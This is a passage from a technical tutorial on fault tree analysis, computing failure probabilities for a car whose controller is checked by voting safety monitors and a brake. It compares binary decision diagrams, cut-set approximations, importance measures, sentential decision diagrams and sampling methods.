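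The diagram for the 1-out-of-3 alarm is a chain of five nodes. A miss by monitor 1 or 2 leads to the next monitor's node, a miss by monitor 3 leads to the end point 1, and an alarm from any monitor leads straight to S. The probability of reaching 1 is 0.001 from S, 0.1009 from M3, 0.01099 from M2 and 0.001999 from M1. The top event has probability 0.00001999, or about 20 in a million scenarios.

### Why multiplying by C is exact

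The last step multiplies 0.028972 by 0.01. This is valid even though the controller and the monitors are not independent, because the probability that two events both occur is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives this as the general formula for an AND gate, and the simple product as the special case for independent events. A scene that causes the controller to err may well cause the monitors to err too, but the miss rates are already probabilities given a demand, so this step needs no further assumption.

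For example, suppose fog is present in 10% of all scenarios but 50% of demands, and a monitor misses 18% of unsafe actions in fog and 2% in clear weather. Its miss rate on demands is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The correct probability of an unsafe action that this monitor misses is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, even though both the controller and the monitor do worse in fog.

An engineer who stages dangers in the ordinary mix of weather will measure a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.036. Multiplying that by 0.01 understates the probability by almost a factor of three.

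### The same method for false alarms

The false-alarm rate is again 0.01 per monitor. For the 2-out-of-3 alarm, the diagram has the four nodes of the voting gate, with the false alarms F1, F2 and F3 in place of the misses. F3 has the value 0.01. F2 has the value 0.0199 if monitor 1 has raised a false alarm and 0.0001 if it has not, so F1 has the value 0.01 × 0.0199 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000298. For the 1-out-of-3 alarm, the values of F3, F2 and F1 are 0.01, 0.0199 and 0.029701, respectively.

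These are the probabilities of a needless stop in a safe scenario when the brake always works. Adding the condition NOT S to the BDD multiplies both results by 0.999.

Compared with the other rule, the 2-out-of-3 alarm avoids about 29,100 needless stops in a million scenarios but lets about 270 more unsafe actions through, or one for every 108 stops avoided. On these invented figures, it is better only if a needless stop does, on average, more than about a hundredth of the harm of an unsafe action.

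### How far the sum of the cut sets is off

Many programs estimate the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, a method called the rare-event approximation. For the car with the 2-out-of-3 alarm, {C, S} contributes 0.00001 and the other three sets contribute 0.0001 each. The sum is 0.00031, which is 7% too high.

The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects the overlap in stages. It subtracts the probability of every pair of cut sets occurring together, adds back every group of three, subtracts every group of four, and so on. Since C belongs to every cut set, we can leave it out and multiply by it at the end. Given a demand, the calculation is

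0.031 − 0.00303 + 0.001003 − 0.000001 = 0.028972,

which agrees with the diagram. The difficulty is the number of terms. Four cut sets produce 15 terms, but the 252 cut sets of the alarm that needs six of ten monitors would produce a number of terms with 76 digits. A BDD represents the same voting gate with 30 nodes.

The corrections hardly matter when hardware faults are rare. In Jahanian's example of a safety function, each sensor is unavailable with probability 0.0009 and each valve with probability 0.0066. The top event has a probability of about 0.000045, and the sum of the cut-set probabilities exceeds the exact value by less than 0.01%.

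Learned monitors may miss far more often than a valve sticks, and the relative error from adding up cut-set probabilities grows with the miss rate. If each of three monitors has miss rate p, the 2-out-of-3 vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, but the cut-set probabilities add up to 3p². The table includes a tighter estimate, the Esary-Proschan bound, which treats the cut sets as independent. All the figures are probabilities given a demand and include the brake.

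| Miss rate of each monitor | Exact | Sum of cut sets | Excess of the sum | Esary-Proschan bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001298 | 0.001300 | 0.2% | 0.001300 |
| 0.1 | 0.028972 | 0.031 | 7% | 0.030671 |
| 0.3 | 0.216784 | 0.271 | 25% | 0.247183 |
| 0.6 | 0.648352 | 1.081 | 67% | 0.738118 |

In the last row, the sum is greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability. The Esary-Proschan bound is also too high, because the cut sets share monitors. With the 1-out-of-3 alarm, the two cut sets share only C, and the bound is exact once the analyst factors C out, as Jahanian recommends.

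The sum overestimates the failure probability, which is safer than underestimating it, and a 7% error is small compared with the uncertainty in most miss rates. But the error can distort a comparison between designs. At a miss rate of 0.3, the sum is 25% too high for the 2-out-of-3 alarm but only 0.1% too high for the 1-out-of-3 alarm.

Rauzy considers the approximation harmless when basic events have probabilities below about 0.001. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, consider it invalid above about 0.01. In their example, a system has six components, each failing with probability 0.1, and the system fails if at least three of them fail. The exact failure probability is 0.01585, the sum gives 0.02, and stopping inclusion-exclusion after the first correction gives 0.01009.

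Large models have a more serious problem, because programs discard improbable cut sets to save time and memory, which makes the result too low. Epstein and Rauzy point out that a program might keep a thousand cut sets of probability 10⁻⁹ and discard a million of probability 10⁻¹¹, whose total probability is ten times as large.

Epstein and Rauzy also built exact diagrams for all 181 accident sequences in a model from the nuclear industry. The usual cut-set method had given wrong results for a significant proportion of the sequences. They treat this as a warning rather than a definitive finding because it comes from one model.

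### Why no known method is fast for every fault tree

Computing a failure probability exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. If every basic event has probability 1/2, all combinations are equally likely, and the probability of the top event is the number of harmful combinations divided by the total number. For the car, that is 12/32 = 0.375. A method that computed such probabilities quickly for every fault tree could therefore also count the solutions of any formula quickly.

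The class of such counting problems is called #P, pronounced "sharp P". A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. No known algorithm solves a #P-hard problem quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. Rauzy notes that the difficulty remains even if the fault tree contains no NOT gates.

Paredes, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues (2018), in *Principled Network Reliability Approximation*, show that, conversely, a probability calculation can be turned into a counting problem. In their example, four links form a square, and the system fails if two opposite corners lose contact. Three of the links survive with probability 1/2 and the fourth with probability 5/8. They replace the fourth with one link in parallel with two links in series, where each new link survives with probability 1/2. This replacement also maintains the connection with probability 5/8,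 because 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8. The new network has six links and 64 equally likely combinations of working and failed links, of which 33 separate the two corners, so the failure probability is 33/64.

A BDD moves the hard part of the calculation into building the diagram. A finished diagram is quick to evaluate, but some fault trees produce diagrams too large to build.

### Which component to improve

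The Birnbaum importance of a component is the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the component's failure probability. If the components are independent, the top event's probability is linear in each component's failure probability, so the importance is the top event's probability when the component has failed minus its probability when the component works. For the brake under the 2-out-of-3 alarm, this is 0.01 − 0.00028 = 0.00972. For monitor 1, the analyst can multiply the probability of reaching its node by the difference between the probabilities of the node's two branches, which gives 0.01 × (0.19081 − 0.01099) = 0.0017982.

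Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the component's state determines whether the system fails. Monitor 1's state determines this when there is a demand, exactly one of the other two monitors misses, and the brake works, which has probability 0.01 × 0.18 × 0.999 = 0.0017982. Rauzy gives a procedure that computes a component's importance in a single pass through the diagram.

| Alarm rule and component | Birnbaum importance | Risk removed if the component never failed | Increase in risk if it always failed |
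|---|---|---|---|
| 2-out-of-3, brake | 0.00972 | 3.4% | 35 times |
| 2-out-of-3, each monitor | 0.0017982 | 62% | 6.6 times |
| 1-out-of-3, brake | 0.00999 | 50% | 500 times |
| 1-out-of-3, each monitor | 0.0000999 | 50% | 5.5 times |

With the 2-out-of-3 alarm, lowering the brake's failure probability by 0.0001 reduces the risk more than five times as much as lowering one monitor's miss rate by 0.0001. However, the brake's failure probability is only 0.001, so even a perfect brake would remove just 3.4% of the risk. The designer should work on the monitors while making sure that the brake doesn't deteriorate, because losing it would multiply the risk by 35. With the 1-out-of-3 alarm, either a perfect brake or one perfect monitor would halve the risk, so the choice depends on which improvement costs less.

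The percentages in the table cannot be summed, because the monitors share cut sets. Under the 2-out-of-3 rule, halving one monitor's miss rate reduces the risk by 31%, but halving all three reduces it by 72% rather than 93%. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand lists a coarse ranking of components as one use of importance measures.

Programs that work from cut sets often report the Fussell-Vesely importance instead. This is the probability that at least one cut set containing the component has occurred, divided by the probability of the top event. Rauzy shows that it differs from the share of risk removed by a perfect component except under the rare-event approximation, although many authors treat the two as the same. For monitor 1 under the 2-out-of-3 rule, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 66% and the share of risk removed is 62%. Rauzy adds that exact and approximate methods rank the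 components differently in many real models, and that most practitioners and regulators ignore the discrepancy.

### Checking a finished calculation

For a small system, the analyst can list every combination of basic events and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Dang and colleagues define the probability of failure as this sum. Given a demand, the combinations in which the brake fails contribute 0.001. When the brake works, the combinations with exactly two misses add 3 × 0.009 × 0.999 = 0.026973, and the one with three misses adds 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The total is again 0.028972. Each additional basic event doubles the list, so 30 events produce more than a billion entries. For a larger system, the analyst can check a reduced version, such as one with three monitors instead of ten.

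Setting every probability to 1/2 checks the logic separately from the data. For the car with the 2-out-of-3 alarm, the result times 32 must be 12. Any other number means there is an error in a gate or in the program.

A second program is a useful check only if it uses a different method. Epstein and Rauzy observe that nearly all tools for large nuclear models had relied on the same cut-set technique, so agreement between them could not expose its errors. One candidate is SCRAM, a risk analysis tool by Rakhimov that *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) lists among its references. The running example helps to identify a program's method, because an exact method gives 0.00028972, summing the cut-set probabilities gives 0.00031, and the Esary-Proschan bound with C factored out gives 0.00030671.

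Two analysts who have drawn separate fault trees for the same design can compare the logic without any probabilities by compiling both trees in the same variable order. The diagrams are identical exactly when the trees have the same structure function. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, names such equivalence tests as an advantage of a unique form. The same test can compare a hand-drawn tree with one that a program has extracted from the architecture.

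Finally, the analyst can set components to always failed or never failed and see whether the answer matches the design.

| Setting | Top event, 2-out-of-3 alarm | Top event, 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never proposes an unsafe action | 0 | 0 |
| The brake always fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All monitors always miss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No monitor ever misses | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Monitor 1 always misses | 0.0019081 | 0.0001099 |
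| Monitor 1 never misses | 0.0001099 | 0.00001 |

The last two rows are the most informative. If monitor 1 always misses, the 2-out-of-3 alarm needs both other monitors to raise an alarm. If monitor 1 never misses, one further alarm is enough, so the result equals that of a 1-out-of-3 alarm whose first monitor always misses. An analyst who reverses the vote in the 1-out-of-3 tree will get 0.01 instead of 0.0001099 when monitor 1 always misses, as if the two working monitors did not exist.

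## How the diagram grows with the architecture and what to use when it is too large

If a system has thirty main units, each with its own backup, and causes harm when any main unit and its backup both fail, its binary decision diagram has 60 nodes in one variable order and more than two billion in another. A diagram may therefore be large because the system is complicated or only because the variable order is bad, and the two problems have different remedies.

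### Counting the functions that are left

After a diagram tests the first few components, the results leave a Boolean function of the remaining components, called a subfunction. The reduction rules merge the nodes of equal subfunctions and delete the test of any component that a subfunction does not depend on. The number of nodes that test a component is therefore the number of different subfunctions that remain after the earlier tests and depend on that component. The size of the diagram is the sum of these numbers.

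For the car with the 2-out-of-3 alarm, once the results for M1 and M2 on a demand are known, the remaining function is the constant 1, M3 OR S, or S. Only M3 OR S depends on M3, so the diagram needs just one node for M3. It has two nodes for M2 and one each for C, M1, M3 and S, which gives the six nodes found earlier.

The same count gives a lower bound on the diagram's size. *On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (Razgon, 2013) states that if the results for the first few components can leave x different subfunctions, every diagram in that order has at least x nodes. To prove that a function has no small diagram, we have to find a point in every possible order where many different subfunctions remain.

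### Three architectures with exact counts

A series-parallel system in which no component appears twice needs exactly one node per component, provided that the order keeps the components of each series or parallel part together. To join two parts with an AND, a program redirects the branches of the first part that end at 1 to the top of the second part. For an OR, it redirects the branches that end at 0. Neither step copies a node, and each component needs at least one node because it affects the result. The car with the 1-out-of-3 alarm is such a system, with five components and five nodes.

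For a voting gate that fails when at least k of n monitors miss, the diagram has to keep track of two numbers, the misses and the alarms so far. The outcome is still open while there have been at most k − 1 misses and at most n − k alarms. That allows k values for the misses and n − k + 1 for the alarms. Each pair of values leaves a different function, so the gate needs

k(n − k + 1)

nodes. Two misses out of three give 2 × 2 = 4 nodes. For 51 misses out of 101 monitors, the formula gives 51 × 51 = 2,601, the largest value for any k with 101 monitors. The gate has about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal cut sets, so listing them is out of the question, while the diagram fits easily in memory. The order of the monitors makes no difference, because the gate treats them all alike.

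Order matters a great deal for systems of pairs. Let a1 be the failure of the first main unit, b1 the failure of its backup, and so on, so that harm occurs if

(a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR … OR (an AND bn).

This is a series-parallel system without repeated components, so the diagram needs only 2n nodes if each main unit is next to its backup in the variable order. If all the main units come first, the diagram must distinguish every combination of main-unit failures, because each failure makes a different backup matter. This takes one node for a1, two for a2, four for a3, and so on, which makes 2^n − 1 nodes for the main units. At b1, the diagram must still distinguish every combination of failures among the other n − 1 main units, which takes 2^(n−1) nodes, and the number halves with each backup after that. The backups therefore also need 2^n − 1 nodes, for a total of 2^(n+1) − 2.

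| Pairs | Partners adjacent | All main units first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 60 | 2,147,483,646 |

The bad order is easy to choose by accident, for example by following a parts list that names all the main computers and then all the backup computers.

### Shared components, weighted votes and meshed connections

The one-node-per-component rule no longer holds when a component appears in several branches. Suppose a system has s shared components and m others, and becomes series-parallel without repetition once the states of the shared ones are known. If the diagram tests the shared components first, it needs at most 2^s − 1 nodes for them. Each of their 2^s combinations leaves a system whose diagram needs at most m nodes, so the total is at most 2^s(m + 1) − 1. With 40 other components, five shared computers give at most 1,311 nodes and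 twenty give at most about 43 million. The true number is often far lower, because many combinations leave the same function of the other components.

If monitors 1 and 2 in the car with the 1-out-of-3 alarm share a camera, both miss when it fails. Adding the camera increases the diagram from five nodes to six if the camera comes before the monitors, and to seven if it comes after them. The later position takes an extra node because monitor 3 then needs two nodes, one for when monitors 1 and 2 have both missed on their own and one for when they have not.

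A switch may also give some monitors more weight than others. The diagram then has to track the total weight so far instead of a count. If the weights are whole numbers and the outcome is settled once the total reaches T, the outcome is still open only for totals from 0 to T − 1. Each component therefore needs at most T nodes, and a diagram with n components needs at most nT.

*Constructing binary decision diagrams using machine learning* (Huseby, 2025) works through a system of six components with weights 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2, which functions if the working components have a total weight of at least T = 20. The bound allows 120 nodes, but the diagram has ten. One reason is that different totals can place the same requirement on the remaining components. If only the first of the two heaviest components works, the other four must contribute at least 12, and if only the second works, they must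 contribute at least 13. No combination of 6, 5, 3 and 2 adds up to exactly 12, so any combination that reaches 12 also reaches 13, and the nodes merge. With weights such as confidence scores to six decimal places, T is so large that the bound is of little use, though merging may still keep the diagram small.

Meshed connections are harder to handle. Suppose an alarm travels to the brake through a network of computers and gets lost if every route contains a broken link. Once some links have been tested, the diagram has to record which computers are already connected to one another, but only for those on the boundary, which have both tested and untested links. Ten boundary computers can form 115,975 different groupings, so the diagram's size depends mainly on how small the boundary can be kept as the remaining links are tested.

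Computing the reliability of a network is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network. Goharshady and Mohammadi (2017), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Network Reliability in Small Treewidth*, give a fast method for networks that can be cut apart at small sets of vertices. At each cut, their program replaces everything behind the cut with a few artificial links between its vertices, and gives those links a joint probability distribution that leaves the reliability of the whole network unchanged. After enough cuts, the remaining network is small enough for the program to try every combination of links. The running time grows linearly with the size of the network, as long as the number of vertices in each cut stays below a fixed limit. They ran the program on the transit networks of several large cities, including London and Tokyo, and believe it is the first exact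 method to handle real networks of this kind.

### Pathwidth and treewidth

Pathwidth makes the idea of a narrow boundary precise. A path decomposition of a circuit is a row of overlapping groups of gates, called bags. Each wire must have both ends in the same bag at least once, and the bags containing any given gate must be consecutive. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the circuit's pathwidth is the smallest width among all its path decompositions. Treewidth is defined the same way, except that the bags may form a tree instead of a row.

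The definitions also apply to a list of minimal cut sets, with components in place of gates and each cut set contained in at least one bag. Suppose n components are arranged in a row and harm occurs if two neighbours fail. The bags {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on give a pathwidth of 1. A diagram that tests the components in row order only has to track whether the previous one failed, and it has 2n − 2 nodes.

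Razgon proves a general bound for formulas in conjunctive normal form, which are ANDs of ORs. A list of cut sets is an OR of ANDs. Negating it gives an AND of ORs and only swaps the end points of the diagram, so the bound holds for cut sets too. Here the bags contain both components and cut sets, and each component shares a bag with every cut set it belongs to. The diagram tests the components in the order they appear along the row. At any point, it needs one bit for each item in the current bag, to record whether a component has failed or whether a cut set has become impossible because one of its components works. With pathwidth p, the diagram has at most a constant times 2^p × n nodes, written O(2^p n).

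For circuits in general, the known bound is much weaker. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier result that a circuit of pathwidth k has a BDD of width at most 2^((k+2) × 2^(k+2)), where the width is the largest number of nodes that test the same variable. This limit is about 17 million for k = 1 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for k = 2, so the bound mainly shows that, at a fixed pathwidth, the BDD's size grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. The paper leaves open whether the double exponential is necessary.

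Amarilli and colleagues get a much better bound, 2^(2(k+1)), by allowing a slightly different diagram called an unambiguous BDD. It may contain OR nodes that branch without testing anything, provided that each combination of failures still has at most one path to the end point 1. The paths remain mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can still be added. The bound is 16 for k = 1 and 4,096 for k = 5. Given a decomposition, building the diagram takes time proportional to the length of the decomposition and exponential in k. Finding the best decomposition is NP-hard, and they recommend a heuristic for practical use.

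They also prove that this growth is unavoidable for a large class of systems. If the size of the cut sets and the number of cut sets per component both stay below fixed limits, the smallest BDD has at least 2^(cw) nodes, written 2^Ω(w), where w is the pathwidth of the list of cut sets and c is a positive constant. An earlier version, *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (Amarilli, Monet and Senellart, 2017), shows that the exponent in this lower bound is proportional to w/(a³d²) if the largest cut set has a components and no component belongs to more than d cut sets.

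The voting gate shows why the limits are needed. Any two of its 101 monitors occur together in some cut set, so one bag must contain them all and the pathwidth is 100. The diagram still has only 2,601 nodes. This does not contradict the theorem, because each monitor belongs to an enormous number of cut sets. Even where the theorem applies, it describes how the diagram grows but does not give its size. For example, in a square grid where harm occurs if two neighbours fail, a is 2 and d is 4, so the exponent is the grid's side length divided by 128, times an unstated constant.

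Systems that branch like a tree fall between these cases. Their treewidth can stay small while their pathwidth grows with the logarithm of the number of components, n, because a single pass through the components must leave some branches unfinished while it follows others. For a list of cut sets with treewidth k, Razgon gives an upper bound of O(n^k) BDD nodes. He also shows that, for every fixed k, some systems need at least a constant times n^(k/4) nodes. So when k is fixed, the BDD for a tree-like system grows only polynomially with n, but the exponent can still make it too large to use.

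### Finding a good order

Ten components have 3,628,800 possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Huseby, citing Bryant, describes finding the best order as a co-NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. For small systems, a program can compare sets of components instead of complete orders, because the number of nodes that test a component depends only on which components come before it. The sequence of those earlier components does not change the set of subfunctions they leave. Twenty components have only about a million sets, but each additional component doubles that number.

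Larger systems need heuristics to order the components. A common one goes through the fault tree from the top, finishing each branch before starting the next, and lists the components in the order they appear. It finds the 60-node order for the thirty pairs and an optimal order for any series-parallel system without repeated components. For a list of cut sets, the order can follow a path decomposition. For weighted votes, Huseby considers it fairly obvious that the heaviest component should come first, although the gain can be small. His example has ten nodes in that order and eleven in reverse. These heuristics take almost no time, but they don't show whether the resulting order is good, and going through the tree may give different orders for two trees that express the same function.

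Sifting improves the component order of an existing diagram. The program moves one component through every position by repeatedly swapping it with its neighbour, leaves it where the diagram was smallest, then does the same for the next component. Each swap takes little computation because it affects only the nodes that test the two components involved. For ten pairs with all the main units first, moving b1 next to a1 reduces the diagram from 2,046 nodes to 1,024. Moving b2 next to a2 reduces it to 514, and continuing in this way brings it down to 20. Sifting can get stuck when an improvement requires moving several components together. Because it needs a diagram to start from, programs usually run it repeatedly during construction, before the diagram fills the memory.

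In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) measured how automatic reordering affected the diagram for a large table of collision-avoidance decisions for drones. The table has 30 Boolean variables, which encode quantities such as distance and speed. In the original order, which listed one quantity after another, the diagram had 902,180 nodes. Reordering reduced this by 46%, to 483,638. The new order mixes the quantities and tests the most significant bits of most of them early. When the program started again from this order, it ended with almost the same one, which shows only that it could find no better order from there, although Boniol and colleagues took it as a sign that the order was close to optimal.

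Huseby's machine-learning method addresses the different problem of building a diagram from examples of component states and system states. At each node, the program splits the examples according to the state of one component. If all examples in a group have the same outcome, the branch ends there. If two groups contain about the same proportion of working systems, the program may treat them as the same function and merge them. In the tests, the program used 10,000 random examples to reproduce the structure functions of the weighted vote and of a five-link network, but it missed some merges. The ordered diagrams still used a component order chosen in advance.

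These tests were easy because six components have only 64 combinations, and each occurred about 156 times. On a larger system the stopping rule becomes unreliable. If every component fails in half of the examples, each test halves the group, so after about 13 tests only one example is left on average and every branch looks settled. Equal proportions are also weak evidence of equal functions. For example, M2 AND M3 is true for a quarter of all combinations, and so is M2 AND S. Huseby says that for large systems the method can only approximate the structure function. An engineer who already has the fault tree gains nothing from the method, but it could help when test results are the only information about a system.

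In the same experiments, Huseby let the program choose a different component to test next on each branch, always the one with the highest estimated Birnbaum importance. For the five-link network, this gave a slightly simpler diagram than the fixed order. Amarilli and colleagues describe functions for which such free diagrams are exponentially smaller than any ordered one. However, free diagrams are difficult to combine. Even deciding whether two of them can both be true at once is NP-hard, so building one gate by gate is impractical.

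### Splitting the system or changing the diagram

The easiest way to simplify a large diagram is to split off modules. A module is a group of components that share nothing with the rest of the system and affect it through a single signal. The analyst computes the module's failure probability separately and replaces the module with one basic event. The car's three monitors form such a module, and its failure probability is the 0.028 already found for the 2-out-of-3 rule.

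Separate diagrams save more nodes when a vote combines several modules. Suppose an alarm fails when six of eleven monitors miss, and each monitor has ten channels and misses when five of them do. The diagram for the outer vote has 36 nodes, and each monitor's diagram has 30. In a single diagram, a copy of a monitor's diagram replaces every node of the outer vote, which makes 36 × 30 = 1,080 nodes. Separate diagrams need 36 + 11 × 30 = 366 nodes, or 66 if all the monitors are identical. If two monitors share a computer, neither is a module by itself. The analyst can then calculate the failure probability once with the computer working and once with it failed, and add the two results, each weighted by the probability of that state.

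If the analyst wants the cut sets themselves, a zero-suppressed decision diagram is more suitable than a BDD. It represents a collection of sets, with each path to the end point 1 representing one set. Its deletion rule removes a node when the 1-branch leads to 0, so a component that does not belong to a set takes up no space on that set's path. The 2 × 10²⁹ cut sets of the 51-of-101 gate fit into 2,601 nodes. A program can find the shortest cut sets or add up the probabilities of all of them without listing any. For the sum, it uses the BDD evaluation formula without the factor 1 − p on the 0-branch. The sum has the same error as the rare-event approximation, so an exact probability still requires converting the collection into a BDD or something similar.

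Some monitors can fail in two ways: they can miss an unsafe action silently, or break down visibly so that the switch leaves them out of the vote. Suppose the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02. Two independent Boolean variables would give a probability of 0.0016 to the impossible case in which a monitor does both. A multi-valued decision diagram avoids this by giving the monitor's node three branches, with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. If the rule treats all monitors alike, the diagram has to track two counts, one for each kind of failure, and n monitors need at most n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 nodes, which is 10 for three monitors and 220 for ten.

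An analyst whose software handles only BDDs can get the same result with two binary variables per monitor. The first records whether the monitor failed, which has probability 0.1. The second is tested only after a failure and records whether that failure was visible, which has probability 0.2 given a failure.

### Circuits that branch over groups of components

A BDD decides one component at a time, which is what makes it awkward for tree-like systems. A deterministic decomposable circuit keeps only the two properties that the probability calculation needs. The inputs of each AND gate share no components, so a program can multiply their probabilities. The inputs of each OR gate can never be true together, so it can add them. The car's function on a demand is

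S OR ((NOT S) AND (at least two of M1, M2, M3)),

and it has this form once the vote is written as separate cases. Every BDD is a circuit of this kind, and evaluation again takes time proportional to the size.

Amarilli and colleagues convert a circuit of treewidth k into a deterministic decomposable circuit of width at most 2^(2(k+1)). The bound for unambiguous BDDs is the same, but with pathwidth in place of treewidth. The new circuit is structured, meaning that all its AND gates divide the components according to one fixed binary tree whose leaves are the components. This tree replaces the variable order of a BDD.

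A sentential decision diagram (SDD) also follows such a tree. Bova and Szeider (2017), in *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*, explain that it generalizes the way a BDD splits on one variable. The tree divides the components into two groups. The SDD distinguishes several mutually exclusive cases for one group and gives, for each case, the function that remains for the other. Bova and Szeider proved that a family of functions has circuits of bounded treewidth exactly when it has SDDs of bounded width. Earlier researchers had shown the same correspondence between circuits of bounded pathwidth and BDDs of bounded width.

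Razgon constructed functions for which SDDs are much smaller than BDDs. The components form groups of r, and the groups form a binary tree of height r. Any two components in the same group or in neighbouring groups share a link, which can also fail. Harm occurs when every link either has failed or has a failed component at one or both ends. Every variable order has a point at which at least 2^(r²/2) different subfunctions remain. With n variables, BDDs therefore need n^Ω(log n) nodes, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, while SDDs need only O(n³).

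This separation matters only for very large systems. If the constant hidden in O(n³) is 1, the lower bound for BDDs first exceeds n³ at r = 11, when the system has about 766,000 variables. The practical case for SDDs rests more on experiments, such as one Razgon cites in which SDDs were orders of magnitude smaller than BDDs built with similar heuristics.

Programs build these representations by combining smaller ones, so the time needed to combine them matters as well as their size. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists which operations can be done in polynomial time when both inputs follow the same order or tree.

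| Representation | AND of two | OR of two | NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SDD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SDD kept in its unique form | No | No | Yes |
| Structured deterministic circuit | Yes | No | No |
| Tree decision diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unique form of an SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function. An analyst who uses this form to compare two fault trees by their diagrams may therefore have to build much larger diagrams.

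Capelli and colleagues introduced tree decision diagrams to remove this disadvantage. Each point of the tree divides the components into those below it and the rest. Fixing the states of the components below leaves a subfunction of the rest, and the smallest tree decision diagram has exactly one node at that point for each different subfunction, not counting the constant 0. This is the counting rule for BDDs, applied to a tree. The smallest diagram is unique, and a program can find it by merging nodes that the rest of the diagram uses in the same way.

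A formula in conjunctive normal form with treewidth k has a diagram of width at most 2^k. For a circuit of treewidth k, Capelli and colleagues give a bound of 3^(k+2), which is 2,187 for k = 5. To compile a formula, the program represents each clause as a diagram of width 2 and adds the clauses one by one, shrinking the result after each step. This takes time proportional to the number of clauses times the number of variables, multiplied by a factor exponential in k. Older methods take only linear time in the size of the formula but are more complicated.

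de Colnet and Szeider (2026), in *Factor Rank*, reduce the width further by storing fewer subfunctions when some are sums or differences of others. In their example, four different subfunctions need only three stored vectors, because the fourth equals the first minus the second plus the third. For some functions the saving is exponential. It does not help with voting gates, whose subfunctions are thresholds that cannot be combined to give one another. De Colnet and Szeider also give a method for changing the tree of a finished diagram, which Capelli and colleagues had left open. They have built prototype compilers and describe their experiments as preliminary, so for now an engineer with a safety analysis to finish will find BDD software the more dependable choice.

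### Simulation with an error bound

If every exact representation is too large, the analyst can draw random combinations of failures and count how often harm occurs. For an event of probability p and N independent draws, the relative standard error is the square root of (1 − p)/(pN). Estimating the car's failure probability of 0.00028972 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 345,000 draws. If the analyst samples only demands and multiplies the result by the probability of a demand, 0.01, the same precision takes about 3,350 draws, because harm is a hundred times as frequent among demands.

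A list of cut sets allows a much better method, usually called Karp-Luby. The program picks a cut set at random, in proportion to its probability, assumes that all its components have failed, and draws the states of the other components as usual. The draw counts only if no cut set earlier in the list has also occurred, so each harmful combination counts once however many cut sets it contains. The fraction of draws that count, multiplied by the sum of the cut-set probabilities, estimates the exact probability.

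For the car on a demand, the sum is 0.031 and the exact value is 0.028972, so about 93% of the draws count. Reaching a relative standard error of 1% takes 700 draws, compared with about 335,000 for plain sampling of demands. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the estimate, 700 draws give a result within 4.5% of the exact value with at least 95% probability.

The analyst does not know the fraction in advance, but with m cut sets it is at least 1/m. The relative standard error is therefore at most the square root of (m − 1)/N, however rare the harm is. For the car's four cut sets, 30,000 draws guarantee a relative standard error of at most 1%. The 51-of-101 gate has about 2 × 10²⁹ cut sets, so the bound is too loose to be useful, but the gate's BDD is small enough to use instead.

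### Which representation suits which architecture

| Architecture | Expected size of the BDD | Suitable representation |
|---|---|---|
| Series-parallel, n components, none repeated | n nodes | BDD that keeps each part together |
| At least k of n monitors miss | k(n − k + 1) nodes | BDD in any order |
| n main units with one backup each | 2n nodes with partners adjacent, 2^(n+1) − 2 with all main units first | BDD with partners adjacent |
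| s shared components, m others in series-parallel | At most 2^s(m + 1) − 1 nodes | BDD with the shared components first, if s is small |
| Weighted vote, whole-number weights, threshold T | At most nT nodes | BDD, usually with the heaviest component first |
| Vote over large separate subsystems | Size of the vote times size of a subsystem | One BDD per module |
| n like monitors with two failure modes each | At most n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 three-way nodes | Multi-valued diagram, or a BDD with two variables per monitor |
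| Long and narrow mesh (small pathwidth) | Proportional to n, with a factor that grows quickly with pathwidth | BDD that follows the length of the mesh |
| Branching system (small treewidth) | Up to a power of n that grows with treewidth | SDD or tree decision diagram |
| Dense mesh | Often exponential in pathwidth | Simulation with an error bound, from the cut sets if the list is short |

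## Shared parts, common causes and failures that depend on order

The calculations so far assume that the monitors miss independently, but a shared cause can make several of them miss together. If the analyst can identify the cause, it gets a separate variable in the fault tree. Unidentified causes require a cruder model, and failures that depend on order or duration require a model that includes time.

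### Searching for shared causes

In *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, Andrews and Tolo describe a common cause as one characteristic, such as location, material or maintenance, that degrades or disables several components. In one of their examples, a technician services several identical sensors in the same wrong way. In another, a single impact cuts the cables of redundant channels because the cables follow the same route. To find such causes, the analyst can list everything that both monitors in each pair depend on, which takes three lists for three monitors and 45 for ten.

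For learned monitors, the list of common causes has to include how engineers made them. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, distinguishes faults in one function, such as detection, from faults in datasets and models, which can affect every function at once. He lists ten points to check, including whether the data include rare events and whether the model has established limits. These checks apply to a single system, but an analyst can also ask whether two monitors would fail the same check for the same reason.

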